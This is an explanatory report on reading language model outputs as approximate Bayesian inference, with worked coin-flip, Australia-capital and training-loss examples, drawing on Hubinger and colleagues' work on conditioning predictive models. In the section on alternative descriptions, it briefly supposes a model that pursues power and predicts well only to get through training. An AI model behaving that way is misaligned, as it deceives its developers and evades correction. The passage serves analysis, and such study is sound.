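# Language model generation as approximate Bayesian inference about the world

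## What does it mean to say that a language model infers something about the world?

Given a passage of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers by repeatedly picking a token according to those probabilities and adding it to the passage. According to the Bayesian account of language models, the passage is evidence about the circumstances that produced it, such as who is writing, in what genre and about which facts, and the model's probabilities approximate the predictions an ideal reasoner would make after weighing that evidence. Bayesian inference is the standard mathematical method for weighing evidence in this way.

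The account is appealing partly because it offers a way to think about fluent but false text. A forecaster who must write something despite having little evidence will sometimes be wrong.

### How a model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. This vocabulary usually contains between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and written θ here. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same during generation.

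The function takes in the tokens so far, starting with the prompt, and computes one score for each token in the vocabulary. A simple formula turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. These numbers are the next-token distribution, p(next | θ, prompt), where the bar means "given". Multiplying next-token probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

p(x₁, x₂, …, x_T | θ) = p(x₁ | θ) × p(x₂ | x₁, θ) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁, θ)

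It is hard to avoid calculating a text's probability one token at a time. Aboulalaâ counts roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, and no machine could store a probability for each. A model can calculate the probability of any one of them from only a hundred next-token distributions.

To pick a token, the program makes a random draw. Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart at a line of length one, cut into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. A token with probability 0.45 owns 45% of the line, so the dart hits it 45% of the time and hits something else more often than not. All the randomness is in the dart. The same weights and the same context always give the same distribution, and two answers to one prompt differ only because the darts landed in different places. (Deployed systems usually reshape the distribution before the draw, for instance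 by cutting off very unlikely tokens. Without such reshaping, drawing token by token gives an exact sample from the model's distribution over whole texts.)

Each drawn token then joins the context for the next step. *Beyond the Black Box* (Dalal and Misra, 2024) uses the word "Protein" as an example: "synthesis" and "shake" are both likely to follow it, and the one drawn changes which tokens are likely next. A reader would say that the text is about biology if the next word is "synthesis", or about the gym if it is "shake". But the procedure consists only of weights, scores and a random draw, with no explicit reference to biology or gyms. The Bayesian account therefore has to be an interpretation of the numbers, and it needs some mathematics of its own.

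### Bayes' rule, with a coin

Let w stand for a hypothesis about something hidden and x for the evidence. Bayes' rule is

p(w | x) = p(x | w) p(w) / p(x)

The prior, p(w), is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in. The term p(x | w) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior, p(w | x), is the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence comes in. Dividing by p(x), the sum of p(x | w) p(w) over all hypotheses, makes the posterior probabilities add to one.

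Often nobody cares about the hypothesis for its own sake and the aim is to forecast what comes next. The Bayesian way to do that is to let every hypothesis make its forecast and to average the forecasts, weighting each by the hypothesis's posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive:

p(next | x) = Σ p(next | w, x) p(w | x), summed over all w

A coin shows how this works. Suppose the coin lands heads with some unknown probability b, its bias, and that before any flips every value of b between 0 and 1 is equally plausible (a uniform prior). Four flips give three heads and one tail. A coin with bias b produces those flips with probability b³(1 − b). The area under that curve from 0 to 1 is 1/4 − 1/5 = 1/20, so the posterior density is 20b³(1 − b). Averaging b itself over this posterior gives the probability that the next flip is heads:

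∫ b × 20b³(1 − b) db = 20 × (1/5 − 1/6) = 2/3

After n flips with h heads, a shortcut gives the posterior predictive probability of heads on the next flip as (1 + h)/(2 + n). *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to evaluate language models that estimate coin biases. The formula covers one flip, so a longer forecast requires applying it again after each new flip.

A more obvious forecast is 3/4, the bias that fits the four flips best. Forecasting as if this single best estimate were certain is called a plug-in prediction. The posterior predictive is lower because biases well below 3/4 still fit the flips tolerably, and the range of possible biases is wider below 3/4 than above it. The difference hardly matters when there is plenty of data. After 300 heads in 400 flips, for example, the posterior predictive is 301/402, or about 0.749. But it can matter a lot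 after only a few flips. If the first four are all heads, the plug-in prediction gives tails a probability of 0, while the posterior predictive gives it 1/6.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The forecast of 2/3 combines two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more information could remove. Here it concerns the coin's bias and would shrink with more flips. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation that remains even when the process is fully known. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, gives the example of a coin known to be fair, where no extra context or training data will help a language model predict flips with better than 50% accuracy.

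For the coin of unknown bias, we can calculate how much there is of each kind of uncertainty. The variance of the next flip, a measure of its spread, is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. Of this, 4/21 comes from the flip itself, averaged over the biases that remain plausible, and 2/63 comes from not knowing the bias. So after four flips, only one seventh of the variance is epistemic. With a uniform prior, the epistemic share after n flips is always 1/(n + 3), which is a third before the first flip and about 0.25% after 400. A forecast near 50% may therefore come from knowing very little about the bias or from being nearly certain that the coin is fair, and we can't tell which from the forecast alone.

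Whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric also depends on the model of the situation. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coin toss. Someone who knew the full physical state of the tossed coin could predict the result with better than even odds, and what had looked like pure chance would turn out to be missing knowledge. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues find the same ambiguity in work on language models. Hou and colleagues (2024) classed the uncertainty that comes from a vaguely worded question as aleatoric, but also proposed to reduce it by asking the user what they meant. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible, so uncertainty that can be removed by asking doesn't qualify.

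Their larger complaint is that machine learning usually treats epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about the weights. A prompt can leave much uncertain even when the weights are known, and distinguishing these two kinds of uncertainty requires two different calculations.

### Two averages that are easy to confuse

In the first calculation the hidden thing is the situation behind the text, w: the facts, the author, the genre, the task. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) models a document in just this way, with a hidden context drawn first and the tokens drawn afterwards given that context. The forecast then averages over situations:

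Σ p(next | w, prompt) p(w | prompt), summed over w

In the "Protein" example, suppose the prompt makes a biology text 70% likely and a fitness text 30% likely, and that "synthesis" comes next with probability 0.2 in a biology text and 0.01 in a fitness text. Averaging over the two cases gives 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.143. A model with one fixed set of weights can output 0.143 without going through the cases one by one, since the forecast depends only on the number its function returns.

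In the second calculation the hidden thing is the weights. Training data D are finite, and many settings of θ would fit them about equally well while disagreeing about prompts that the data did not cover. Bayes' rule assigns each setting a posterior probability p(θ | D), and the forecast averages over the settings:

∫ p(next | θ, prompt) p(θ | D) dθ

Suppose two settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, but one gives "synthesis" a probability of 0.143 and the other 0.05. If those were the only two candidates, and were equally probable before seeing the data, the average over weights would be 0.0965. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes the average over all possible settings as an infinite ensemble of networks, each weighted by its posterior probability. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) notes that this average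 can't be computed exactly for a large language model, so engineers who want it have to approximate it.

Training produces a single θ, and ordinary generation uses that θ for every token rather than averaging over possible weights. With respect to its weights, then, an ordinary language model is a plug-in predictor, like the person who forecasts heads at 3/4. With respect to the situation behind the prompt, it may still behave like the person who forecasts 2/3, because a single function can produce outputs that already average over situations. Averaging over weights and averaging over situations are independent, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a philosophical paper on Hume and causal learning, makes the point that even if a trained network predicts as a Bayesian would, it does not follow that its training was Bayesian updating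 over the weights.

Notation adds to the confusion because several papers on the subject, including BayesBench, use θ for the hidden quantity that the model must infer from its prompt. This report uses w for that quantity.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

Researchers can mean different things when they call a language model Bayesian. The weak claim is that the model's next-token probabilities resemble the posterior predictive distribution of some sensible Bayesian reasoner who has seen the same prompt. The strong claim adds that the model internally represents hypotheses about the world, updates them as evidence comes in, and uses them to produce its forecasts.

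Dalal and Misra come close to stating the weak claim in full generality. They describe the pre-trained model as the source of the prior, the prompt as new evidence, and the next-token distribution as the resulting posterior. In *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI*, Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) build a method on a similar idea for prompts that consist of worked examples. They argue that it is easy to grant that some hidden w exists, because w can be the table of probabilities for every possible example. But they acknowledge more openly than Dalal and Misra that a further claim, that a language model's predictions approximate the average over w, "must be assumed".

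Researchers can also test whether a language model infers, and they often use coin flips. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that language models shown flips of a biased coin broadly follow Bayesian updates, and that most of the deviations come from poor priors. Samanta and colleagues found that seven open models of 3 to 70 billion weights followed Bayesian updates less closely. The forecasts moved in the right direction, but the smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5 and the larger ones frequently overshot towards 0 or 1.

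The strong claim needs evidence from inside the model, however well the outputs match, because very different internal processes can produce the same forecast. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) offers some such evidence for small transformers (the type of network behind nearly all current language models). It proposes a mechanism that eliminates hypotheses step by step across the layers.

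Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, divide the difference between the two claims into four requirements. A model should act as a Bayesian would, represent the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes, make choices that depend on those beliefs, and use the right calculation to get from beliefs to choices. They test this with an assistant that recommends one of three flights in each round to a user whose preferences it must infer from earlier choices. They compared two versions of Gemma-2 9B, a small model that Google released in 2024. One was further trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and the other on the flights that users actually preferred.

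The first, Bayes-trained version agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%, where guessing would give 33%. Simple statistical read-outs of the models' internal states recovered beliefs about the user's preferences from both versions, though more accurately from the first. The researchers then overwrote part of the internal state with a pattern representing a different belief, and checked whether the recommendation changed exactly when it should have under the new belief. On a balanced score, the first version reached 0.77 and the second 0.52, which is close to chance. The second version therefore carried information about the user that its recommendations seemingly did not use. It met the first two requirements and failed the last two, which the first version met only in part. The original model, without either kind of extra training, met none of the four on this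 task. These results are a good reason not to infer the strong claim from a decent match in outputs, or even from a successful read-out of beliefs.

The strong claim also involves hypotheses about the world, and Aboulalaâ doubts that token probabilities express beliefs about them. He writes that a next-token probability of 0.7 is an estimated frequency of a token, not a degree of belief in any proposition. A defender of the Bayesian account can accept this, because the account represents beliefs by p(w | prompt) and treats token probabilities as forecasts derived from them. A harder problem is that a model trained only on text gets all its evidence about events through reports, and how often people report things doesn't match how often they happen. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* cites a comparison by Paik and colleagues (2021), in which text-only models' estimates of the colours of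 objects followed the frequencies in text more closely than they followed human judgements of colour. A model could do excellent Bayesian inference about what people write and still be wrong about the colour of bananas. To correct for this, its hypotheses would have to cover how reports come to be written as well as what they describe.

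## When a model reads a prompt, what is it conditioning on?

Every language model conditions on its prompt in a sense that follows from the rules of probability alone. People who agree on the mathematics still disagree about whether the prompt also works as evidence about the world.

### What the chain rule guarantees

Multiplying a language model's next-token probabilities gives every text a probability, so the model defines a probability distribution over texts. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) defines the probability of a prefix as the total probability of all texts that begin with it. Conditioning on a prompt means keeping the texts that begin with that prompt, dropping all others, and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one.

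Suppose a toy model can produce only four texts: "rain today" with probability 0.12, "rain tomorrow" with 0.28, "sun today" with 0.45 and "sun tomorrow" with 0.15. The two that begin with "rain" have a total probability of 0.40, so given the prompt "rain", the probability of "tomorrow" is 0.28/0.40, or 0.7. This equals the model's next-token probability for "tomorrow" after "rain", because the model computes the 0.28 by the chain rule, as 0.40 × 0.7.

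A very patient user could get the same results by sampling whole texts from nothing and throwing away every one that didn't start with the prompt. Unmodified sampling is therefore exact conditioning. (There is one technicality, which Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, mention: a next-word predictor could put some probability on texts that never end, although common models meet conditions that rule this out.)

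But a network with random weights also conditions exactly on its prompt. It has a distribution over gibberish, and the prompt selects the gibberish that starts in the right way. The Bayesian account needs something more, namely that the distribution is a mixture over situations:

p(x) = Σ p(x | w) p(w), summed over w

Every distribution over texts satisfies even this formula if each w can be one complete text, because the distribution is then a mixture of individual texts. The claim is substantive only if it restricts w to things like authors, genres and facts, and requires the same situations to account for the model's output on many different prompts. If the distribution has that form, a prompt changes the forecast by making some situations more probable and others less.

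### The training data as a camera

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues defend a claim of this kind in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They start from a thought experiment by Christiano and colleagues, in which a camera watches a diamond in a vault and a machine learns to predict the camera's future images. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, the images can look the same as if the diamond were still there. So the machine could predict every image perfectly without its predictions revealing whether the diamond is there.

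On this view, a language model's training data is like a photograph of the world, and the camera is the whole procedure that produced the data. Things happen, people write about some of them, some of the writing reaches the internet, a company scrapes and filters it, and software cuts it into tokens. Predicting those tokens well requires a model of the world and a model of the procedure. To continue a prompt, the predictor has to work out which states of the world would probably have produced the prompt's tokens through this procedure, and forecast the next token from those states.

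Hubinger and colleagues call a prompt an observation conditional. The prompt is evidence that a certain text exists, and the model must infer, among other things, whether the text's content is true. For example, a user can condition the model on a news report of a bridge collapse but not on the collapse itself. The report is evidence of a collapse only to the extent that such reports are rarer when bridges stay up.

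What a model infers from a text depends on what its weights already capture about the world. Hubinger gives the example of a report that he has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. A model that also captured that he grew up there might instead infer that there had been an earthquake. A model can also infer facts about the past from text about the future. For example, a report that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow implies that the treasure was there yesterday.

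Hubinger and colleagues also tried two prompts on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (roughly, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), the model continued that there was unfortunately no single solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the heading, after the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. In Bayesian terms, the extra words changed what kind of document this probably was, but they could not have changed how much anyone knew about alignment. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a document claiming to solve the problem need not contain the model's best attempt at solving it. These examples illustrate the idea more than they test it, because each is a single completion from a model that had received further training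 on human feedback.

In *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a forum post written under Hubinger's mentorship, the prompt describes a property of the world and the model samples from the likely worlds that have it. The post's example is a prompt that introduces the last public broadcast before an asteroid strike. According to the post, a powerful model would work out how society had changed by then and when communications would fail. But if the prompt is only evidence of a text, the likely author is a novelist, because training data contain plenty of stories about asteroid strikes and no transcripts recovered after one. The post raises the question of whether the distribution of text differs from the distribution of worlds, and guesses that the difference won't matter much for extracting useful research, though it seems to matter a great deal in the asteroid example.

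### A misspelled question about Australia

A small example shows how the evidence works. Suppose careful authors write 70% of all texts and always name Canberra as Australia's capital. Careless authors write the other 30%, and they name Sydney two times in three. Given a prompt such as "The capital of Australia is", which both kinds of author are equally likely to write, the probability of "Sydney" is

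0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.20

Now suppose that the prompt contains a misspelling that is four times likelier to come from a careless author. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the author is careless rises from 0.30 to

(0.3 × 4) / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1) = 1.2/1.9 ≈ 0.63

and the probability of "Sydney" rises to 0.63 × 2/3, or about 0.42. It has more than doubled, although Canberra is still the capital and nothing in the prompt suggested otherwise. The misspelling was evidence about the author.

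The same arithmetic shows why a user can't simply instruct such a predictor to be right. Suppose the prompt includes the sentence "I have checked this carefully." If careless and careful authors write that sentence equally often, it doesn't change the probability of "Sydney." It helps only if careful authors write it more often, and it does harm if people mostly write it when they haven't checked.

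### Other descriptions of the same behaviour

A system with no representation of authors could produce exactly these numbers by following a rule of thumb that raises the probability of "Sydney" after spelling mistakes. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge several alternatives to their description. A language model might be a loose collection of heuristics, a model of which tokens tend to follow which, or a simulator that imitates one human author at a time. It might be an agent pursuing some goal, such as grammatical sentences, a low training penalty, accurate predictions over the long run, or even power, in which case it would predict well only to get through training. Or it might be a "general inductor", which considers every computable process that could have generated its data.

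They reject several of these by asking what could predict text well enough to reach human level at other tasks. Real predictors would eventually outperform agents that optimize only for grammar. A model of individual authors alone would also fail, because what people write depends on what is happening around them. It could not anticipate, for example, that an author in a flooded town will write about the flood. They don't expect a model to represent the whole world in equal detail, since distant events that hardly affect the text are hardly worth modeling.

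Hubinger and colleagues' case against heuristics is much weaker. They argue that predicting humans, who pursue goals, should require some degree of optimisation, and that any version of the heuristics view must allow for the fairly complex mechanisms researchers have already found inside language models. But a large and well-organised collection of heuristics could include such mechanisms, and the boundary between such a collection and a model of the world isn't obvious. They expect that settling how models get from an understanding of the world to an output will require inspecting the models' internals.

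Hubinger and colleagues also mean the Bayesian picture less literally than it may seem. In an online discussion, a reader objected that describing models in terms of hidden states and backward inference was an extremely strong claim and probably untrue. The reply on the group's behalf was that nobody expected models to carry out such inference literally, and that both ideas were "conceptual handles for thinking about how a predictor might work." Their description is therefore close to the weak claim, which concerns outputs.

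### News from 2030

The difference between a text and its content matters most when the content lies in the future. Suppose someone asks a model for a news article from 2030, hoping for a forecast. If the model's training data end in 2026, they may contain many texts dated 2030, but all of those are fiction, speculation or mistakes. If data collection stops in 2026 in every situation w that the model allows for, a genuine article from 2030 has a prior probability of zero, and updating on the prompt by Bayes' rule can't raise it. Adding realistic detail to the prompt would only make it more probable that the author is a skilful novelist.

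A model is more likely to predict real future text if it gives some probability to the data having been collected later. Hubinger and colleagues note that training texts come from many different dates, so a predictor need not treat a few more years of data as implausible. Their best guess, though, was that the models of the time mostly wrote present-day text that claimed to be from the future. They asked an earlier GPT-3.5 model whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, but it could also reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It accepted a report of snow in New York in July, and a report of Democratic success in midterm elections dated to years without any midterms. Hubinger and colleagues drew only the weak conclusion that the model treated future-dated text as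 fiction, and the pattern looks too erratic for any clear inference about dates.

As a remedy, Hubinger and colleagues suggest labeling each training document with metadata, such as its date and web address, so that a user could condition on a trusted news site and a date in 2030. A label attached by the people who collected the data is harder to fake than a date typed at the top of a story, so fiction would be a much less likely explanation for the prompt. Labels would also let the user condition on a source and date without also conditioning on the wording of a heading.

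Labels are still observations and can be wrong, so Hubinger and colleagues want developers to keep false labels out of training entirely. The choice of which documents get labels can also mislead the model. If most texts whose labels name an author are academic papers, naming a novelist in the label may make the output more academic. No training document carries a genuine label from 2030, so how the model extends the pattern from earlier years is unknown. Hubinger and colleagues propose training on texts in date order as another way to teach extrapolation, but admit that this mostly gives practice at predicting a very short time ahead.

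Experiments with labels have had mixed results. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put web addresses in front of training documents, then left them out for the last 10% of training so the model would also work without them. Models learned faster this way, and adding a suitable address to a prompt, even an invented one, could steer the output. But tests with scrambled addresses showed that the labels helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source. This is less encouraging for a label like 2030, because no training documents come from that year.

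*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found a similar benefit from web addresses. A model trained with them needed 60 billion tokens to match the average score on nine tasks that a standard model reached with 100 billion. Labels for quality, topic or format did not noticeably change the speed of training.

Training with labels can even make a model worse at inferring the hidden structure behind a text from a short passage. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found this using artificial languages, where the researchers knew the structure behind every text. This makes sense in Bayesian terms, because a model that regularly receives w in training gets less practice at inferring w from x. A developer who wants users to be able to condition on a label may therefore have to accept worse inference when users don't supply one.

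### Frequencies, best answers and beliefs

Suppose a model responds to the misspelled question by giving "Sydney" a probability of 0.42. Wagner and Abend argue that researchers often misread such numbers because they fail to distinguish between how often people write something, how good an answer it would be, and how likely it is to be true.

They illustrate this with a biased coin. A model that continues a story about the coin should write "heads" as often as similar stories do, which depends on how people write about coins. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model asked to guess the next toss should always guess heads. That guess is right 60% of the time, whereas randomly guessing heads 60% of the time and tails otherwise would be right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). For a user who wants to know how the coin behaves, the right answer is 60% heads, and neither of the other distributions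 gives that figure.

Wagner and Abend express the difference with a formula. Let b stand for a writer's beliefs and f for a way of turning beliefs into words, such as reporting the most likely outcome or picking an outcome at random. The probability of an answer is then

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(f | prompt) p(f(b) = answer), summed over f

This equals the probability of the event only if the writer's beliefs are correct and the writer picks answers at random in proportion to those beliefs, which few people do.

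Researchers have often found that models put more probability on an answer than its chance of being correct, and called the models overconfident. Wagner and Abend reply that a system aiming for the best answer should put nearly all its probability on its best guess, however uncertain that guess is. Similarly, they argue that the probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" should reflect how often writers continue that way, but should be close to one if a prompt asks which word is most likely to follow. Hu and Levy (2023) had expected a perfect model to give the same distribution in both cases.

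This strengthens Aboulalaâ's objection to reading token probabilities as beliefs, but a mixture over situations can accommodate it because w can include the purpose of a text. A quiz question is evidence that the text that follows will come from a writer trying to be right, while the opening of a story is evidence of a different purpose. Developers also change the balance after the initial training by rewarding models for good answers, and the distribution may then stop tracking the frequencies of text at all.

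Even an accurate mixture may be the wrong thing to sample from. Wagner and Abend imagine a model that, when asked whether the Earth is flat or round, answers "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% of the time and "not sure" otherwise, following a 2022 survey of American adults. They recommend asking the model to state probabilities in its text instead. A model asked how likely it is that Sydney is Australia's capital should give a figure near zero, even when 0.42 is the right probability for continuing the misspelled prompt with "Sydney". They admit that the probabilities models state are often poorly calibrated (events given 80% don't happen 80% of the time). They see this as a failure of knowledge or reasoning that better models could fix, whereas token probabilities would be the wrong quantity even in a perfect model.

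### Can text settle what the world is like?

Another defect of the 0.42 figure is that different distributions can produce it. It is equally consistent with a distribution in which Canberra is certainly the capital and the author is probably careless, and one in which all authors are careful and there is a 42% chance that the capital is Sydney.

Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, bases a general objection on this kind of ambiguity. Training shows a model strings of words but never whether they are true. If the facts were different but the text were the same, training would produce the same model, with the same output for any given prompt. Bouyamourn therefore calls truth an "unidentified nuisance parameter", a quantity that affects what we care about but that the data can't determine. For example, "Donald Trump won the 2020 presidential election"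 could be the most likely continuation of some prompt even though Joe Biden won. Bouyamourn adds that training only on true sentences would not solve the problem, because a model produces new sentences, which can resemble true ones without following from them.

This argument shows convincingly that nothing in ordinary training guarantees truth. It does less to show that text carries no information about the truth, because it keeps the text fixed while changing the facts, and in reality the facts help to cause the text. If Trump had won in 2020, newspapers, court filings and diaries from the following years would all have been different. If Sydney were the capital, reports of parliamentary debates would have Sydney datelines. A predictor that captures the real cause can anticipate all of these texts together, which is the core of Hubinger and colleagues' argument that predicting text well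 requires modelling the world behind it. Whether training actually produces such models has to be tested by experiment, since the argument only addresses what good prediction would require.

Bayes' rule also shows where the reply fails. For two possible worlds, w₁ and w₂,

p(w₁ | x) / p(w₂ | x) = [p(x | w₁) / p(x | w₂)] × [p(w₁) / p(w₂)]

If both worlds would produce every text with the same probability, the first ratio on the right is always 1, and reading never changes the odds. This may be the case for two worlds that differ only in what someone ate on an unrecorded evening in 1950. Reading can change the odds on whether Canberra is Australia's capital, because that fact has affected what a great many texts say.

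A prompt may leave open a question that the training data as a whole would settle. Corielli (2026), in *Formalizing the Sufficiency Gap*, shows this with a source of zeros and ones that either alternates strictly or behaves like a fair coin, where the reader can't see which. In a simplified version, the source never switches between the two, and both are equally likely at first. After the symbols 0, 1, 0, the probability that it alternates is already 0.8, since a fair coin continues the alternation twice in a row only a quarter of the time. An ideal predictor therefore gives the next 1 a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the source is a coin, the right figure is 0.5. The predictor's inference is still correct and its training was sufficient, but the prompt doesn't reveal which kind of source produced it and happens to look like alternation.

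Corielli then adds an outside signal, such as a retrieved document or a tool's output, that identifies the type of source with known reliability. A signal that the source is the coin makes the coin the more probable explanation only if the signal's reliability exceeds the probability of alternation given the text alone, here 0.8. A 90% reliable signal lowers the forecast from 0.9 to about 0.65, while a 70% reliable one lowers it only to about 0.82. A language model can use the signal only if it learned in training what such signals indicate.

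## How do fixed weights come to approximate the world?

A prompt can make a careless author or a biology textbook a more probable source of the text only if the weights already capture what text from such sources is like. The weights acquire this only from text, during training. Hubinger and colleagues' "camera" is the process by which events are recorded in people's writing, which then becomes the training data D. Training turns D into one setting of the weights θ, and θ determines the next-token distribution. Each of these steps introduces its own errors.

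### From events to weights

Training text gives a distorted record of the world, first because people choose what to write about. A plane crash gets more coverage than a million safe landings, so the record would be skewed even if every sentence in it were true. Many sentences are also false, because their writers were mistaken, lying or writing fiction.

The training data are also finite. Dalal and Misra picture an ideal text model as a table with one row of next-token probabilities for every possible prompt. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but any training set covers only a tiny fraction of even the sensible ones. Limited capacity forces a network to compress the table, and prompts that are similar after compression get similar predictions. Training improves the weights in small steps and may stop far from the best setting the network allows.

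Let q(x) be the probability that the world, its writers and the people who collect the data produce the text x. q doesn't match the facts exactly, because people select what to write and collect, and some of what they write is false. The model's distribution, p(x | θ), differs from q because the data are finite, the model's capacity is limited and optimisation is imperfect. Corielli similarly distinguishes the process that depends on the circumstances, the probability law of the text alone, and what a model has learned of that law. More data, a larger network and longer training can bring p(x | θ) closer to q, but they don't bring q closer to the facts.

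### What the training penalty rewards

Training penalises a model by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Because the chain rule multiplies next-token probabilities, the log losses of the tokens add up to the log loss of the whole text. If texts come from q, the expected log loss is

−Σ q(x) log p(x | θ), summed over x

Replacing −log p(x | θ) with −log q(x) + log [q(x) / p(x | θ)], which is the same number, splits the sum in two:

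expected log loss = −Σ q(x) log q(x) + Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x | θ)]

The first term is the entropy of the text, its average unpredictability for someone who knows q perfectly. It doesn't depend on the weights. The second is the KL divergence from the text to the model, the extra loss from predicting with p(x | θ) when the texts come from q. It equals −Σ q log (p/q) and can't be negative. Because log t is never greater than t − 1, Σ q log (p/q) is at most Σ q (p/q − 1), which is at most zero because q sums to one and p sums to no more than one. The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so expected log loss is lowest when the model reproduces q exactly.

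In the Australian example from the previous section, when the preceding text has no misspellings, authors continue "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 80% of the time and "Sydney" 20% of the time. The entropy of this distribution is 0.72 bits, which is also the expected loss of a model that answers 80/20. A model that answers 60/40 has an expected loss of 0.85 bits, of which 0.13 are KL divergence. A model that gives "Canberra" 99% has an expected loss of 1.34 bits. This last model gives the correct answer most often, but training penalises it most because one author in five writes "Sydney".

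About 0.45 bits of the entropy come from not knowing whether the author is careful, since a reader who could tell careful authors from careless ones would have only 0.28 bits of uncertainty on average. A prompt that reveals more about its author lowers the achievable loss, so training rewards a model for picking up on misspellings.

So a model at the minimum forecasts text correctly, including the mistakes people make. Its forecasts can still be wrong for prompts that q would never produce, because the average KL divergence leaves those prompts out. Rare prompts have very little weight in that average. If a prompt appears in one document in a billion, a bad forecast there adds only a billionth of its KL divergence to the average. Developers also cannot calculate the KL divergence from the loss they observe, because nobody knows the entropy of human writing.

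In practice, training minimises the average loss on D rather than the expected loss under q. The perfect solution to that problem gives each of n different training documents a probability of 1/n and every other text zero, which makes it useless. Real networks avoid this partly because they lack the capacity to memorise everything. Limited capacity causes errors, but it also pushes the network towards regularities that carry over to new text.

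### One set of weights for many coins

Suppose the training data consist of millions of records of coin flips, each from a new coin whose bias is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A network reads the flips so far and predicts the next one. It can't store the bias of any coin in its weights, because the next record comes from a different coin. But of all the records that begin with three heads and one tail, two thirds continue with heads. So the prediction with the lowest expected log loss after those four flips is a 2/3 probability of heads, which is the posterior predictive probability from the first section.

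The same holds for text. If each document depends on a hidden situation w, the true next-token distribution q(next | prompt) is the average over situations described in the first section, so a model that matches q outputs that average. Statisticians call this amortised inference. Training does the heavy computation once, and afterwards a single forward pass through the network gives the forecast for any prompt.

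A network could memorize the right prediction for every record of up to four coin flips, because there are only 31 such records, counting the empty one. There are more than 10³⁰ records of a hundred flips, so the network has to learn something like a rule. This is the main reason to expect a model with fixed weights to compute posterior predictions rather than recall them. How well it computes them depends on what its architecture can express.

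Ye and Namkoong (2024) work out a case by hand in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*. Each training sequence is a series of input-output pairs with its own hidden slope, drawn from a normal distribution centered on zero. Each output is the slope times the input, plus noise. A single-layer transformer predicts each output from its input and the earlier pairs. Ye and Namkoong assume that the variance of its forecasts is correct and study only the means. The forecast then amounts to a crude estimate of the slope, multiplied by a learned matrix.

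The best multiplier is small when there are few pairs, because a slope near zero is the better guess until more evidence accumulates. In the simplest case, where inputs have variance one and the noise has the same variance as the slopes, their formula gives a best multiplier of t/(t + 3) after t pairs. This is 0.25 after one pair, 0.77 after ten, and close to 1 after a thousand. But the network has one multiplier for all positions, so training produces a weighted compromise that is too large after the first few pairs and too small after many. The amortised answer here only approximates the Bayesian one, and the error comes entirely from the network's limited capacity, because the calculation assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

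### A prior fitted to the data

The coin network's forecast of 2/3 relied on a uniform prior, which came from its training records. The records could instead have come from a mint that makes nearly fair coins, with biases distributed like a uniform prior updated on 49 heads and 49 tails. The best forecast after three heads and one tail would then have been 53/104, or about 0.51. A network with the same architecture, trained on those records, would have given a different answer to the same prompt.

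Ye and Namkoong interpret pretraining in general as a form of empirical Bayes. A traditional Bayesian statistician chooses a prior over hidden quantities and a rule for how those quantities produce data. In empirical Bayes, the statistician instead adjusts the prior to make the observed data as probable as possible. Pretraining maximises the same quantity, the total log probability of the observed sequences, but it adjusts the forecasts directly, so the prior is only implied by the fitted forecasts.

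Ye and Namkoong restrict the claim to sequences whose order doesn't matter, such as a patient's answers to a list of separate questions, because de Finetti's theorem then guarantees that a hidden quantity exists. The units of these sequences are documents or question-and-answer pairs rather than tokens, since the order of words in a sentence matters. Ye and Namkoong call the observation "tautological" and say that their contribution is conceptual rather than practical.

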